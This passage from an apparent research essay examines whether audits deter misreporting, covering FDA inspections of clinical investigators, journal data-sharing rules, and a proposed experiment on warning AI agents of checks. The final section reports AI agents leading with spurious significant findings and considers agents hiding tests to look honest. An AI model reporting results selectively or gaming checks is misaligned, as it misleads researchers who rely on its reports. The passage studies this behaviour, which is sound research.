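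It is much harder to say whether the audits caused the fall, because no comparable group of trials went without them. The rules for running trials, the training of investigators and drug companies' own monitoring could all have improved during the same 12 years. The FDA also reorganised in late 1987, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. A change in how inspectors classified a deficiency could lower the percentage without any change in the trials.

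The percentage of bad results also depends on which investigators the FDA inspects. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department found that in fiscal year 1999 the FDA inspected 468 of nearly 14,000 clinical investigators and did not pick them at random. Drug Industry Daily's *FDA GCP Inspections Increase; Violations Drop, Says 15-Year Study* (2013) describes a change in the mix of inspections in later years. Objectionable findings became much rarer, but inspections prompted by specific concerns became more common in the United States, and routine audits became more common in emerging markets.

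The long-run records do not settle the question either. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) covers 9,481 inspections from 1977 to 2009, of which 3.9% led to official action. Both of Glick's percentages are higher, so either the rate kept falling after 1989 or he used a broader definition. For 2012 to 2020, GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports serious deficiencies in 3% of clinical research inspections, which is consistent with either explanation.

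Minor failings remained common. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 89% of the routine audits between 1977 and 2009. The most common was departing from the study's plan, which they found in about a third of inspections.

The deterrence condition gives another reason for caution. Inspecting 468 of 14,000 investigators is a rate of 3.3%. Even if inspections never missed a violation or raised a false alarm, the penalty would have to be at least 30 times what the investigator gained to deter a violation. Investigators whose data support a new drug's approval face a higher risk of inspection, and the FDA can impose serious penalties on them. But their standing among other researchers may hardly suffer. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 articles from trials in which inspectors had found significant violations. Only three mentioned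 the problems, and no journal later published a correction or retraction that acknowledged them.

### Rules that only make checking possible

Many journals require authors to share their data and code, so anyone can check an article, though no one has committed to doing so. The evidence is mixed on whether that possibility alone changes what authors report. In *The Significance of Data-Sharing Policy* (2023), Askarov and colleagues found that data-sharing rules reduced excess significance in economics (statistically significant results beyond the number that the studies' power could explain). Brodeur, Cook and Neisser (2024), in *p-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy*, found no evidence that such rules reduced p-hacking.

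Neither result comes from random assignment. Journals decide when to adopt the rules, and authors who dislike them can submit elsewhere, so a journal's articles may change because different authors are submitting. The two studies also measure different things, and a rule could reduce the excess of significant results without removing the suspicious pile-up just past the significance threshold.

A small effect, or none, from rules on sharing data and code would be unsurprising, because few people ask for the data and re-running the code does not reveal hidden trials. The rules should have more effect where somebody routinely reanalyses the data with different choices.

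### Whether a warning would change an AI agent's reports

The experiments on selection by AI agents described earlier did not vary the agents' chance of being checked, so they do not show whether a warning would make agents select less.

A direct test could use Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials with no real effect, where GPT-6.1-Sol led with a significant finding 88% of the time. The experimenter would tell a random half of the agents that someone will test a stated share of reports on new data. With 100 datasets in each group, the experiment would detect a fall from 88% to 70% almost nine times in ten, but a fall to 78% just under half the time. Detecting a small change would take several hundred datasets.

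Some of the agents should receive only a reminder to be careful, with no mention of a check. If they improve as much as the warned agents, the warning worked only as an instruction to be careful. The stated chance of a check should also vary. An agent that weighs the risk should report less selectively when the chance is 50% than when it is 5%, while an agent that reacts only to the word "check" should behave the same in both cases.

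In the Gujarat study, the engineers repeated readings in both groups, whether or not the auditors expected it. To measure the effect of warning agents about a check, an experimenter should likewise test every agent's finding on new data and keep a complete log of its analyses. Otherwise an agent that responded to the warning by disclosing fewer of its tests could look more honest than one whose reporting did not change.

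Some of the datasets should contain a real effect, because an agent warned of a check might report nothing to be safe. A fall in false findings would be much less useful if true findings fell by the same proportion.
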